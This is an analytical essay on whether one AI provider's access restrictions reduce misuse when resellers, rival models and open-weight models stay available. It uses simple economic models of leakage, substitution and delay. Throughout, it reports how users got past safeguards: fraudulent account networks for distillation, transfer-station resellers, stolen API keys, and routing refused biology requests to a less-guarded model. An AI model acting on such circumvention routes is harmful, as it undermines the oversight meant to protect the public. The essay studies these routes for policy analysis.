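# Whether access restrictions by one AI provider work when other channels stay open

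## What one provider can restrict, and which channels stay open

A provider is a company that makes an AI model and decides who may use it. An access restriction is a limit that a provider sets on who may use its models, from where, or for what purpose. A restriction is unilateral when it binds only one provider and leaves its competitors free to serve the same people.

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, unilaterally restricted access based on ownership. Its terms already forbade using Claude outside a list of supported countries, which excludes China and Russia. The new rule also barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported country, "regardless of where they operate" (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban therefore covered, for example,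 a Singapore software company with a Chinese parent, which the country list had not excluded.

Anthropic complained that Chinese firms had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic argued that a subsidiary abroad remains under that pressure, so its work with Claude could serve a foreign military. Anthropic's other concern, which is at least partly commercial, was that firms could train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, and then compete with American and allied companies.

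An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also accepted that some of the business would go to rivals, as Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*. The size of the estimate suggests that the older rule, based on a list of countries, had probably let many Chinese-owned firms through. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already blocked traffic from China to its API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model) in 2024. Anthropic's ownership test was new, but the rule was not quite the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, although Semafor called it that.

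A provider can enforce a rule about who owns its customers only as well as it knows those customers. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some customers for proof of identity, through what the industry calls know-your-customer checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical government photo ID, not a scan or a copy, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm called Persona receives both. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic applies the checks only to "a few use cases". Access from an unsupported country or unauthorised resale can trigger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

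### Hosted models and open-weight models

Anthropic can shut a customer out because Claude is a hosted model, one that runs on servers its provider or a partner controls. Customers send requests to these servers and get answers back, but they never get a copy of the model. With each request, the provider can check the account, log the text, refuse to answer, or close the account permanently.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The maker can stop offering the download or publish a better version with a stricter licence, but existing copies keep working and nobody can withdraw them. The maker also can't check requests to those copies, because it never receives them.

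OpenAI distinguishes safeguards trained into a model, such as refusing harmful requests, from those in the systems and people around it. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's rules for resellers, gives traffic monitoring, logs, key management and human review as examples of the second kind. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained-in safeguards, and can retrain the model to weaken those too.

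Withdrawing access to a hosted model stops future requests but cannot recall past answers. A firm that has already collected many of Claude's outputs for distillation keeps them after its account closes, so detecting distillation quickly matters more than how firmly the provider enforces the ban.

### Kinds of restriction

The oldest and simplest kind of restriction is by location. Providers can refuse service based on a user's apparent location, which is called geoblocking, but they also restrict access by contract, and the contract covers more than the block does. Anthropic's commercial terms limit both customers and the customers' own users to its list of supported countries. The terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for Claude on Google's cloud did the same, so buying through Google did not change which countries were allowed.

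Ownership restrictions apply to a company wherever it sets up. Anthropic's wording has broadened slightly since 2025, and by November 2026 its rules also covered companies controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported country, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), though Anthropic called this a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that the rules also bar employees of a company registered in Russia from using Claude, even if they live in a supported country. Russian media had reported this rule as new, but Meduza found that the page containing it had not changed since May.

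Identity checks and vetting require customers to show that they qualify before they can get or keep access. In the strict form, called vetted access, a provider releases a model only to users it has approved. Providers tend to reserve this for frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) that they judge too dangerous for the public. Evans (2026) reported that Anthropic released only a limited version of its model Mythos for this kind of reason.

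Identity checks can also affect the wrong people. A paying subscriber in New Zealand with a Russian passport lost a Claude account after a check, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic's published rules don't exclude anyone for nationality alone, and the company has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results to EconoTimes. One passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after another on 12 November, while others kept using Claude as before. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by then, so it is impossible to say how often the checks catch the people the rules exclude.

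A provider can also block certain uses without excluding the customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) governs how people use Claude and does not exclude any industry as such. It covers everyone from chatbot users to customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers. Penalties include warnings, slower service and loss of the account, and automatic safeguards can stop individual answers as the model produces them.

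A provider can restrict a use without telling users. In June 2026 Anthropic made its model Fable less helpful with requests about building frontier models and didn't show users that it had done so. After a backlash, it promised to tell them when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Telling users involves a trade-off, because someone who knows about a block can go straight to another model. Someone who doesn't know may waste weeks on poor answers, which a provider presumably wants for a hostile user but certainly not for an honest one.

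Finally, a provider can withdraw a hosted model altogether, or a government can make it do so. That same month, Washington blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models days after their release (Techzine, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), European businesses that had built Claude into their daily operations were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off such systems without warning or appeal. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Neither the block nor the restoration would have been possible with a downloaded model.

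### Channels

A channel is any way of obtaining a capability, and the provider's own website is only one of them. When the provider closes that one to somebody, several others may stay open:

- Cloud platforms and partners, such as Microsoft and Google, sell the same hosted model under their own accounts, so the provider depends on the partner to know who the customer is.
- Resellers buy access and sell it on. In China people call the unauthorised ones transfer stations, because they pass each customer's requests along through accounts held abroad. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are in this trade, according to an occupant whom The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes.
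- Some countries do not enforce the provider's rules, since those rules are private contract terms and breaking them need not break any law. A reseller or subsidiary there has only the provider to fear.
- Rival hosted models come from competitors who have no such rule, or who have the same rule and check less.
- Open-weight models need no one's permission once somebody has downloaded them.

People can reach the restricted model itself through cloud platforms, resellers and countries that do not enforce the restrictions. When the people a restriction was meant to exclude do this, it is called leakage. Rival and open-weight models are substitutes, meaning different models that do the same job for the excluded user. A provider can try to reduce leakage by watching accounts and pressing its partners, but on its own it can do nothing about substitutes except make its own model harder to copy.

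A small case from April 2026 shows how leakage and substitution combine. The co-founder of a Beijing AI start-up had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, despite Anthropic's ban on customers in China. He lost access in the week after Anthropic announced its identity checks, and told The Information that he did not know whether the new rule was the reason. By the weekend he was using Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI also banned customers in China but did not ask for identity documents.

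### Keeping people out, delaying them, and knowing who they are

Whether Anthropic's rules failed in that case depends on their purpose. A restriction may aim to keep certain people out, delay them, or let the provider know who is using its model, and it can do badly at one and quite well at another.

The ownership rule was written to exclude foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, but it did not keep them all out. In July 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had been giving employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources and did not indicate the scale of the access. Anthropic had also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology group,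 of a very large distillation campaign in mid-June, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

Delay needs a different measure. Suppose a provider releases a model that can do something new, and a blocked firm needs *L* months to reach it through a leak. Suppose also that the best available substitute trails by a capability gap of *G* months, the time until some other model can do the same thing. The firm waits for whichever comes first, so the rule delays it by

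$$D = \min(L, G).$$

If a leak takes three months to find and a substitute is six months behind, the restriction delays the firm by three months but doesn't stop it from getting the capability. If the provider then closes leaks faster, so that finding one takes a year, the delay rises only to six months, because the substitute has caught up by then. Once finding a leak takes more than six months, better enforcement adds no further delay, at least for that capability.

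The Beijing founder was delayed by a few days, assuming Codex did his work as well as Claude Code had. Other users met new identity prompts in November 2026. EconoTimes mentions some who said they had paid for access for a year or longer and others who reported interruptions to their work in Claude Code. If the rules exclude any of these users, the rules had failed to keep them out but were now at least slowing them down. This effect may be small. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* pointed out that China already had strong models of its own, and doubted that the ownership rule would have much effect until training runs on advanced chips far outgrew what Chinese hardware allows. In the terms above, it claimed that *G* was small.

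The gap also limits how much danger a restriction can remove. Analysts use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a downloadable model gives an attacker nearly the same help with a cyberattack, blocking the attacker's access to the better model removes only the added risk from the difference between them.

The aim Anthropic states most openly for its identity checks is to know who its users are. Anthropic begins its page on the checks by saying that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". A check can serve that aim without excluding anybody. The Chinese passport holders who kept their accounts were no longer anonymous to Anthropic, so if one of them later misused Claude, the company would already have that person's name.

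But excluding users can leave a provider knowing less about what they do. When a user leaves a provider's own service for a transfer station, the provider sees only the reseller's accounts, and when a user leaves for an open-weight model, it sees nothing. OpenAI responded in October 2026 by announcing that, from 20 November, any service that gives others direct access to its models needs its approval. Approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards and investigate suspected violations, and according to Huxiu, a user banned on one of them is to be banned on the rest. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI would rather keep resellers it can supervise than drive them all out, partly because they can watch for distillation on its behalf. That motive is Huxiu's guess, though it fits the design of the rule.

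People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether a provider should restrict access on its own. Some think blocked users go elsewhere, so the provider loses their business and can no longer see what they do, with very little gain in safety. Others think a restriction is worthwhile even if some users get around it, because many give up and the rest are delayed, which gives defenders time. A third group thinks providers, cloud platforms and governments must share restrictions, because a limit on only one company leaves every other channel unchanged.

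## The view that blocked users go elsewhere

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has made the fullest case that a block mostly sends people round it. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) wrote that "access blockage rarely stops determined users". She argued that a block makes access more expensive, which creates a business for anyone who can lower the price. China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, produced a thriving trade in VPNs, which carry users' traffic past it, and rules that demand proof of identity produced a trade in identities. American AI companies have added location blocks, phone and card checks and finally live face scans, and Qian found that somebody now sells a way round each of them.

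Bans on individual sellers do little because specialists divide up the trade. Some supply accounts, some run the transfer stations, others find customers, and hardly anyone runs the whole chain. When a provider shuts one station, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian thinks a replacement can open within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and notes that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place". In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries Anthropic does not supply. The operator was back within days, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

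Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by the national security site Lawfare, expected that under any restriction short of an outright ban "market participants will be able to adjust" (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). The export order of June 2026, which cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it stopped practically everyone. Uren's reason is that the labs that distil models are only some of the customers in a trade that also takes money from students, professors, hobbyists and companies.

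Some people who hold this view add that denying access helps rivals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time to obey the June order, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a new model as free of export-control risk. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent in one day of trading (Fortune, 2026), and the company used the ban in its publicity.

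Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that the timing was no coincidence. They are surely right about the publicity, but training a large model takes time, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order came. The order gave Z.ai a sales pitch and probably some customers, but the model was coming anyway. Z.ai was also less independent of American models than its pitch implied. Anthropic reported that Z.ai was using fraudulent accounts that same June to collect Claude's reasoning as training material for its GLM models.

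Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, applies a longer-run version of the argument to chips. Demand for capability "does not disappear when one supply channel is closed", Sun writes, but shifts to others. When American controls make foreign chips scarce, Chinese firms turn to domestic computing, which local governments subsidise more generously. One Beijing district refunds 40 per cent of computing costs on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on others. The subsidies tie the firms to the state's priorities and reward them for gaining capability by any route, including distillation, which then prompts calls in Washington for tighter controls. Sun argues that this loop continues only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models, and grants that the controls have raised Chinese costs and slowed some transfers. A block by a single AI company should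 push firms into this loop less strongly than a chip ban does, since they can turn to another American model before building their own.

### How a user picks a channel

These arguments share a picture of how people choose, which fits in one line. A user takes the channel with the highest value times quality minus cost, and goes without if every channel would be a net loss:

$$\text{choose the channel } c \text{ with the largest } v\,q_c - k_c, \text{ or none if all are negative.}$$

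Here *v* is what full access to the restricted model is worth to the user, *q* is the fraction of that value a channel delivers, and *k* is the channel's total cost to the user, including time, trouble and the risk of being swindled. Economists have used similar rules to study digital piracy. *Piracy and Competition* (Belleflamme and Picard, 2007) models small-scale copying as vertical differentiation, where buyers agree on which version is better but differ in what they would pay for it. *Private or Public Law Enforcement?* (Darmon and Le Texier, 2014) studies enforcement when users also have an illegal channel that nobody monitors, which is close to the position of a provider whose users can download a rival model.

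To illustrate the rule with an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model. Of these, 700 are casual and value full access at $50, 250 are committed and value it at $500, and 50 are determined and value it at $50,000. The official channel costs $20 and has quality 1. A reseller costs $100 in money and trouble and has quality 0.8. An open-weight model costs $300 to set up and run and has quality 0.7. The table gives each person's net gain from each channel.

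| Group | Number | Official channel | Reseller | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 700 | $30 | −$60 | −$265 |
| Committed | 250 | $480 | $300 | $50 |
| Determined | 50 | $49,980 | $39,900 | $34,700 |

When every channel is open, all 1,000 users choose the official one. When the provider blocks it, the casual users give up, because the reseller is worth its price only to someone who values full access at more than $125. The other 300 move to the reseller. Nobody picks the open-weight model, which costs more than the reseller and is worse, but all 300 would move to it if the reseller closed too.

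Now suppose that a casual misuser with full access does 1 unit of harm, a committed one 10 and a determined one 1,000, and that harm shrinks in proportion to quality. Harm before the block is

$$700 \times 1 + 250 \times 10 + 50 \times 1{,}000 = 53{,}200,$$

and after it

$$0.8 \times (250 \times 10 + 50 \times 1{,}000) = 42{,}000.$$

The block gets rid of 70 per cent of the misusers and 21 per cent of the harm. Even that 21 per cent owes little to keeping people out. The 700 who gave up account for 700 units of the fall, and the other 10,500 units, about 94 per cent of it, come from the reseller's poorer service. Had the reseller delivered the full model, harm would have fallen by 1.3 per cent. In general, if *s* is the share of harm done by the people who give up, the block cuts harm by

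$$1 - q(1 - s),$$

where *q* is the quality of the channel that the rest move to.

So the result depends heavily on how honest resellers are, and recent audits suggest that many are not. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 by asking them and the official services the same knowledge questions. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed detectably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The sample was also not random, and it left out services without an English interface, which must exclude much of the Chinese trade. An earlier audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), found a starker case, which Qian cites. A service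 sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical benchmark, while the official one scored nearly 84.

In the example, the harm falls mostly because the resellers cheat. A provider can't easily rely on that, because a determined misuser has good reason to look for one that doesn't cheat. Eleven of the 20 resellers showed no detectable difference in the first round of Wu and colleagues' tests. If the 50 determined users find a faithful reseller at the same $100, while the committed users accept quality 0.8, the block cuts harm by only 2.3 per cent.

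The reseller's $100 may also be too high. Qian reports that Chinese buyers often pay about a tenth of the official price for Claude, though they also bear risks. If the price and risks together came to $30, even the casual users would gain from switching, and the block would exclude no one. Harm would still fall by 20 per cent, but only because everyone would be using a worse model.

### What the provider stops seeing

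Qian also argues that blocking can leave a provider knowing less about its users, because it sees a transfer station's accounts instead of the people behind them. A station spreads many people's requests across a changing pool of accounts, which makes it much harder to spot the patterns that would reveal misuse on a single account. Qian worries that a terrorist could get access by the same route as a programmer who merely lives in a blocked country.

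Gomes (2026) argued in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that where users have no supervised alternative, a restriction may "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk", because demand moves from auditable services to unaudited ones. Gomes was writing chiefly about limits on open-weight models. The evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This suggests that some employees get around bans, but the survey did not measure how many stopped using the tools.

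The case of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May supports part of this view. According to Anthropic, the platform reached Claude through a service that keeps no record of what users send. After the ban, the platform's developer changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's models, which had looser safeguards. Anthropic could then see, at most, the requests that Claude would accept.

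Yet Anthropic found all this out by investigating its own traffic. It also traced another reseller account, shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers, and identified one customer's grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In another case, the Chinese lab Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing the surveillance footage. When users come through a reseller, the provider generally can't see who they are but can still see their requests. In the invented example, closing the reseller as well would push the remaining 300 to the open-weight model. Harm would fall from 42,000 to 36,750, but the provider would no longer see their requests.

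Qian also argues that blocking feeds crime. Sellers who collect real people's faces and documents to pass an AI company's checks can resell them for opening fraudulent bank accounts or making deepfakes, which harms the people they were collected from, often in poorer countries. Stations also keep full copies of prompts and answers, which are valuable for training models and for blackmail. Qian marked the systematic sale of these logs as unverified, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, cautioned that her account rested largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anthropic has since reported that the Chinese company SenseTime trained its models on transcripts bought from data vendors, and that another, MiniMax, set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect users' exchanges with AI models. Anthropic competes with both firms and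 is hardly neutral, but its claims are specific. The size of the trade in logs is unknown.

It is less clear that blocking created this market. Qian's 2025 article *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found resellers already offering discounts of 70 to 90 per cent before Anthropic introduced its ownership rule or identity checks. Many of the sellers had experience topping up game accounts and unlocking other foreign services. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes the trade to high prices as well as regional limits. Wu and colleagues ran their tests from the United States, where there is no location block to get round. If Anthropic lifted its rules, the Great Firewall and the demand for cheap tokens would remain. The trade in faces for AI accounts is different, because nobody has to supply a face until a provider asks for one. Qian's criticism therefore applies more strongly to identity checks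 than to location blocks.

### Who does the harm, and how good the substitutes are

The example supports the view because it assumes that 50 of the 1,000 misusers do 94 per cent of the harm. If all 1,000 did 10 units of harm each and made the same choices as before, the block would cut total harm from 10,000 units to 2,400, a fall of 76 per cent. With a reseller of quality 0.8, the block halves harm if the people who give up were responsible for 37.5 per cent of it.

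Harm may come disproportionately from determined users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the misuse risk from the largest open models mainly to well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

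Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest otherwise. Anthropic headed its findings on cybercrime "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." A politically motivated hacker and several people seeking money each ran campaigns against multiple victims that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. If unskilled people can now do serious damage, the casual group matters more than the example allows. But the choice rule sorts people by how much they want access, not by skill. The politically motivated hacker was using stolen API keys, which someone who gives up at the first obstacle would not do. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable. The argument depends on how much harm would come from people who quit when access gets slightly harder, and nobody has measured that.

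Blocked users can find closer substitutes for some tasks than for others. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Blocking only the closed model would have achieved very little on that measure, though this is one test of models now more than a year old. The gap is wider for programming. Qian said in WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that Chinese models were six to nine months behind and that developers could plainly tell.

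The grey market is also evidence about whether blocked users have equally good alternatives, because people don't usually put up with a reseller's risks for a model that is no better than one they can use freely. Some of Qian's buyers in 2025 had other complaints about the Chinese lab DeepSeek, such as overloaded servers and refusals to discuss anything near politics, but by 2026 developers were paying for better code. This creates a tension in the view, because the busier the resellers are, the clearer it is that the block leaks and the harder it is to believe that blocked users have equally good models to go to.

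For a misuser, a model's quality also depends on whether it will do what it is asked. Z.ai tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it judged both less protected. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in an unsupported region got past the location rule and spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the damage by blocking this work on its stronger models, so the researcher ended up on the weakest, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.

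Suppose the provider in the example adds safeguards that halve the hosted model's value to a misuser, to 0.5 on the official channel and 0.4 through the reseller, while the open-weight model stays at 0.7. The 50 determined users now prefer the open-weight model before any block, because it gives them a net gain of $34,700, against $24,980 on the official channel. Safeguards alone reduce total harm from 53,200 to 36,600. Also blocking the official channel reduces it only to 36,000, because the people who do most of the harm have already switched to the open-weight model.

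All these figures assume that harm falls smoothly with model quality, but some harms require a minimum level of ability. If an attack needs 90 per cent of the restricted model's ability, a substitute at 70 per cent may be useless for it, and a block could prevent the attack. If the attack needs only 60 per cent, the same substitute is good enough and the block prevents nothing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", since people can copy or rebuild even a closed model. That argument is persuasive for capabilities that have already spread, but a frontier model's newest capabilities have not, and blocked users may have no equally good substitute for those until another developer catches up.

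## The view that friction and delay are worth having

People who defend restrictions by a single provider usually accept that some blocked users will get around them. They argue that many others won't bother, and that while the rest look for a way in, there is time to fix the weaknesses a misuser would have exploited.

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave a new model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software instead of releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and many companies would soon have models just as capable. Anthropic therefore expected the restriction to stop working before long, and wanted its partners to find and fix the flaws in their own software before then.

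### If experts gain nothing

In the invented example of 1,000 misusers, the 700 casual ones gave up, while the 250 committed and 50 determined ones moved to a reseller with a quality of 0.8. Harm fell by only 21 per cent, because the determined users caused nearly all of it.

Suppose instead that the determined users are experts who could do the same damage without AI. Full access then adds no harm for them, but let it add 10 units for each casual or committed user. Everyone makes the same choices as before. Added harm before the block is

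$$700 \times 10 + 250 \times 10 + 50 \times 0 = 9{,}500,$$

and after it

$$0.8 \times (250 \times 10 + 50 \times 0) = 2{,}000,$$

a fall of 79 per cent. People giving up account for 7,000 of the 7,500 units, so the result barely depends on whether resellers cheat. If the reseller delivered the full model, harm would still fall by 74 per cent.

Qian and the defenders of friction could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the policy, because they have different misusers in mind. If each expert with the model adds *x* units of harm, the block reduces total harm from 9,500 + 50*x* to 2,000 + 40*x*, a cut of half when *x* is about 183. So the block removes at least half the harm unless an expert gains more than about 18 times as much destructive power from the model as a casual user does.

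The case for friction also depends on resellers remaining a nuisance to use, because a cheap enough reseller would attract casual users too. Defenders of friction should therefore worry about cheap resellers at least as much as about clever attackers.

### Whom the models help

The best direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a biology laboratory on five tasks, done with a harmless virus, that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had ordinary internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

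Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

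So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, ten units of added harm for a casual user looks far too high for biology in mid-2025. That doesn't help the opposing view much either, because if the models of the time added little for novices or experts, there was little risk for restrictions to reduce. However, Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might gain more than novices because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

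Developers' tests suggest that newer models now help trained people quite a lot. Anthropic describes its tests of each model's abilities and risks in a system card published with the model. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, gave only "limited" help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that its much stronger Mythos 5, with the safeguards removed, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

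By September, Anthropic had results from biologists who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 under controlled conditions. They gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

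*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November figures for Mythos 5.2 from its system card, and they are higher again. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without it. But none of the plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model still couldn't replace the few world-class specialists whom a novel weapon would require. Mowshowitz agreed, though he doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a model that could.

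So experts now gain something, at least in time saved. On this evidence, the people who seem to gain most are those with good scientific training who lack the particular speciality. It is unknown whether they gain 18 times as much as novices, since these tests measure hours and graders' opinions, and Anthropic is testing its own products. Anthropic isn't sure how much its models help people with only an undergraduate science degree, so it treats its strongest models as if they help significantly. The case for friction is stronger in hacking, where unskilled people have already run serious campaigns with Claude's help.

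### What defenders can do with the time

The argument for delay does not depend on anyone giving up permanently. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner developed this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), while arguing against trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation indefinitely.

Toner starts from the premise that training the best model costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She thinks chip controls can still limit who trains the most advanced models, because that takes enormous clusters. But stopping novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid means restricting a fixed level of ability, which gets harder every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less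 and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

Toner concludes that people should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread and use the time before they do, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. A provider can delay the end by restricting its model, and Toner supports this kind of "precautionary friction". Better forecasting makes the buffer begin earlier without restricting anyone's access.

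Her suggestions for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and training the people who run critical infrastructure. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already sorted such measures by where they interrupt a harm. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a thief learns less (remedy). All of these would also help if the criminal used a rival's model or a downloaded one, which a provider's block can't prevent.

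A second invented example shows how much a lead is worth. Suppose a restricted model can find flaws in widely used software, and blocked attackers need six months to get something equivalent. If defenders need four months to fix what the model exposes, the six-month lead covers all of the work. If they need twelve, it covers half. With *D* for the delay and *F* for the time defenders need, the share they finish before attackers arrive is

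$$\min\left(1, \frac{D}{F}\right).$$

Delaying attackers until defenders have fixed half the flaws can remove more than half of the exposure. Suppose there are 1,200 flaws and defenders fix 100 a month. Without a lead, attackers arrive when all 1,200 are open, and the number falls to zero over a year, which adds up to 7,200 flaw-months of exposure (a flaw-month is one flaw open to attackers for one month). With a six-month lead, attackers find 600 flaws open, and these close over the next six months, for a total of 1,800 flaw-months, or three-quarters less. The first month of delay prevents the most exposure because that is when the most flaws are unfixed.

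The argument for delay assumes that defenders start work on the first day. If they start only when the attackers arrive, a six-month lead achieves nothing. The argument also assumes one kind of threat at a time. Toner says she doesn't much like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique might also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the lead without warning.

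Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists sceptical of restrictions, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get. If so, they say, the urgent job is to strengthen defences, because a policy that relies on one chokepoint fails all at once when somebody finds a cheaper way to train a model. They concede that restrictions might help in the short run, and differ from Toner mainly in how much effort they would put into extending that lead.

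### Reasons that hold even if users go elsewhere

Some arguments for restricting access hold even if every blocked user finds an equally good model the next day. One is that a provider should avoid complicity in harm. A shopkeeper has reason to refuse to sell a knife to someone who has announced a plan to stab a neighbour, even if the shop next door would sell one. Similarly, Anthropic can decline to help build military tools for a government it regards as hostile, even if other companies would help.

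Sellers often argue that refusing a sale is pointless because somebody worse will make it, and sometimes they are wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said companies defended plans to send hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips to the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, by saying that China would otherwise offer the same deal. Her interviewer objected that China couldn't make the chips, and she agreed that the argument had nothing to do with what China could do.

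Leakage weakens the argument from complicity, but substitutes don't. A provider has no part in what a blocked customer does with a rival's model, but if the customer comes back through a reseller, the provider's own model is still doing the work, as Claude did for Moonshot's customers. Anthropic didn't know at the time, which surely lessens the blame, but it has a reason to keep looking for leaks.

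The argument is also weaker for some of the people Anthropic's rules exclude. It applies much better to a company controlled by a hostile state than to a student in a blocked country who wants help with homework. Anthropic also says its aim is for AI to serve "US and allied strategic interests", and readers who don't share that aim have less reason to see a sale as wrongdoing.

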